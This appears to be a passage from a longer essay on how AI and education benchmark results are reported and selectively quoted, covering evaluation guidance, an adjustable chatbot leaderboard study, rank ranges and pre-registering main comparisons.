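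On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* invited comments on another draft. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI.) Uplift is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. AISI's December tests did not measure uplift.

Standard reports are meant to make omissions easier to notice. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. If every report used the same headings, a missing model setting would be obvious. The Canadian officials expect templates to become more common but warn that very rigid ones could encourage gaming.

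This guidance is for people who run tests, but much selective use comes from people who quote the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not cover the interpretation of results. Ten governments and institutions support it, including the United States, Britain and South Korea. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the American practices are also voluntary. Government buyers may have more influence, because they can refuse to consider a product that comes without the figures they asked for. NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation during federal procurement.

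### A leaderboard that users can reweight

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a leaderboard that lets readers choose which kinds of tasks to include in the ranking. They used 135,634 votes on 53 models that Arena collected between April and July 2025. They sorted users' requests into eight broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 still narrower ones. About 30% of the requests concerned software or AI, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to programmers' needs. More than 1,000 requests were simple greetings, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons.

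The models' ranking depended on the topic. The correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

Some of these differences are probably noise. An average topic had about 2,560 votes, or fewer than 100 per model, and Jung and colleagues used plain win rates, which do not adjust for the strength of opponents. But MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics is hard to explain by luck. It won 138 contests and lost 30, which gives a z above 8 relative to its results on other topics. Across 53 models and 53 topics, the largest z expected by chance alone is about 3.6.

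A buyer who gives mathematics all the weight still gets a ranking of what users like, which only partly reflects accuracy. Jung and colleagues had two AI models check the answers to mathematical questions and kept only the cases where both models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, users preferred the right one 74% of the time.

Jung and colleagues then watched ten people use the leaderboard. All had professional or academic experience with AI, and each had a 45-minute session to pick the best of ten models for a task, such as customer service or tutoring. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they had selected. Another dismissed a 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. Several opened a broad topic and excluded the parts that were irrelevant to their work.

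These are sensible ways to read a leaderboard, but the study had no comparison group, so the participants might have been just as careful with an ordinary one. Jung and colleagues also did not check whether the chosen models worked well. A stronger test would assign some people the ordinary leaderboard and others the adjustable one, then try each person's chosen model on real tasks.

Researchers could test rank ranges in a similar way. Doshi and colleagues' experiment with investors showed that a bad rank can lower people's ratings even when they have the same economic figures. For Lithuania, one group could see "22nd" and another "20th to 29th", with Germany's position in the same format. Both groups would say whether the results established that Lithuania had done better than Germany, which ranked 23rd with a score that was not significantly different. If 60% of the first group and 45%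 of the second wrongly said yes, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Rebuilding the ranking

Anyone can turn a table of averages back into a ranking. Lithuania's presentation lists all 91 science scores in order beside the range, so a journalist can count down to 22nd in a few seconds. The OECD's list of ties is also ordered by score. Alphabetical order would only mean that readers had to sort the scores first, and withholding the scores would remove evidence that is better than the rank.

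Journalists have a good reason to make the effort. As Singer told Walsh (2018), in *Testing the Global Education Tests*, rankings "give you the lead for the story". A publisher that wants them to use something else has to offer an equally short lead, such as "Nineteen systems did better than Lithuania and 62 did worse", which also lets a reader work out the range. This would probably change what hurried reporters copy, but reporters determined to find a ranking would probably still look for one.

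### Choosing from more figures

More detail also gives a selective user more to choose from. The chance of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good models rises from 64% with 20 independent categories to about 93% with 53. Adjustable leaderboards add to the problem, because there are about nine quadrillion ways to include or exclude 53 topics. Jung and colleagues themselves warn that users may choose settings that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A salesperson could adjust the topics until the company's model came first and then present the result as tailored to the customer.

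The publisher could name a few main comparisons before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. For PISA, these could be the change in a country's own score, the number of systems significantly ahead of it, the share of pupils below Level 2 and the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils. With four comparisons, requiring a z-score of 2.5 instead of 1.96 keeps the chance of finding even one false difference to about 5%. With 53 comparisons, the threshold would have to be about 3.3, and many real differences would fall below it.

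The international network's guidance supports part of this idea. The network asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because a precise definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. But it doesn't ask them to choose their main results in advance. Evaluators would also have to publish a list of those results before the test, so that outsiders could check that they had kept to it.

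Naming the comparisons in advance restricts the publisher more than the people who quote the results. A company could still advertise its model's best result out of 53 topics, but a customer could see that this was not one of the main comparisons and ask how the model did on the main ones. The publisher should still report unexpected findings, such as the opposite gender gaps among PISA's strongest and weakest pupils, and label them as unplanned.

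The method's value depends on which comparisons are chosen. The OECD's old measure of equity would have been an obvious choice for a short list, and it made Spain look better than it should have. South Korea's ministry says it agreed the scoring rules beforehand. That would have stopped the ministry from adjusting the weights to save a favourite, but Motif's elimination still depended on those rules.
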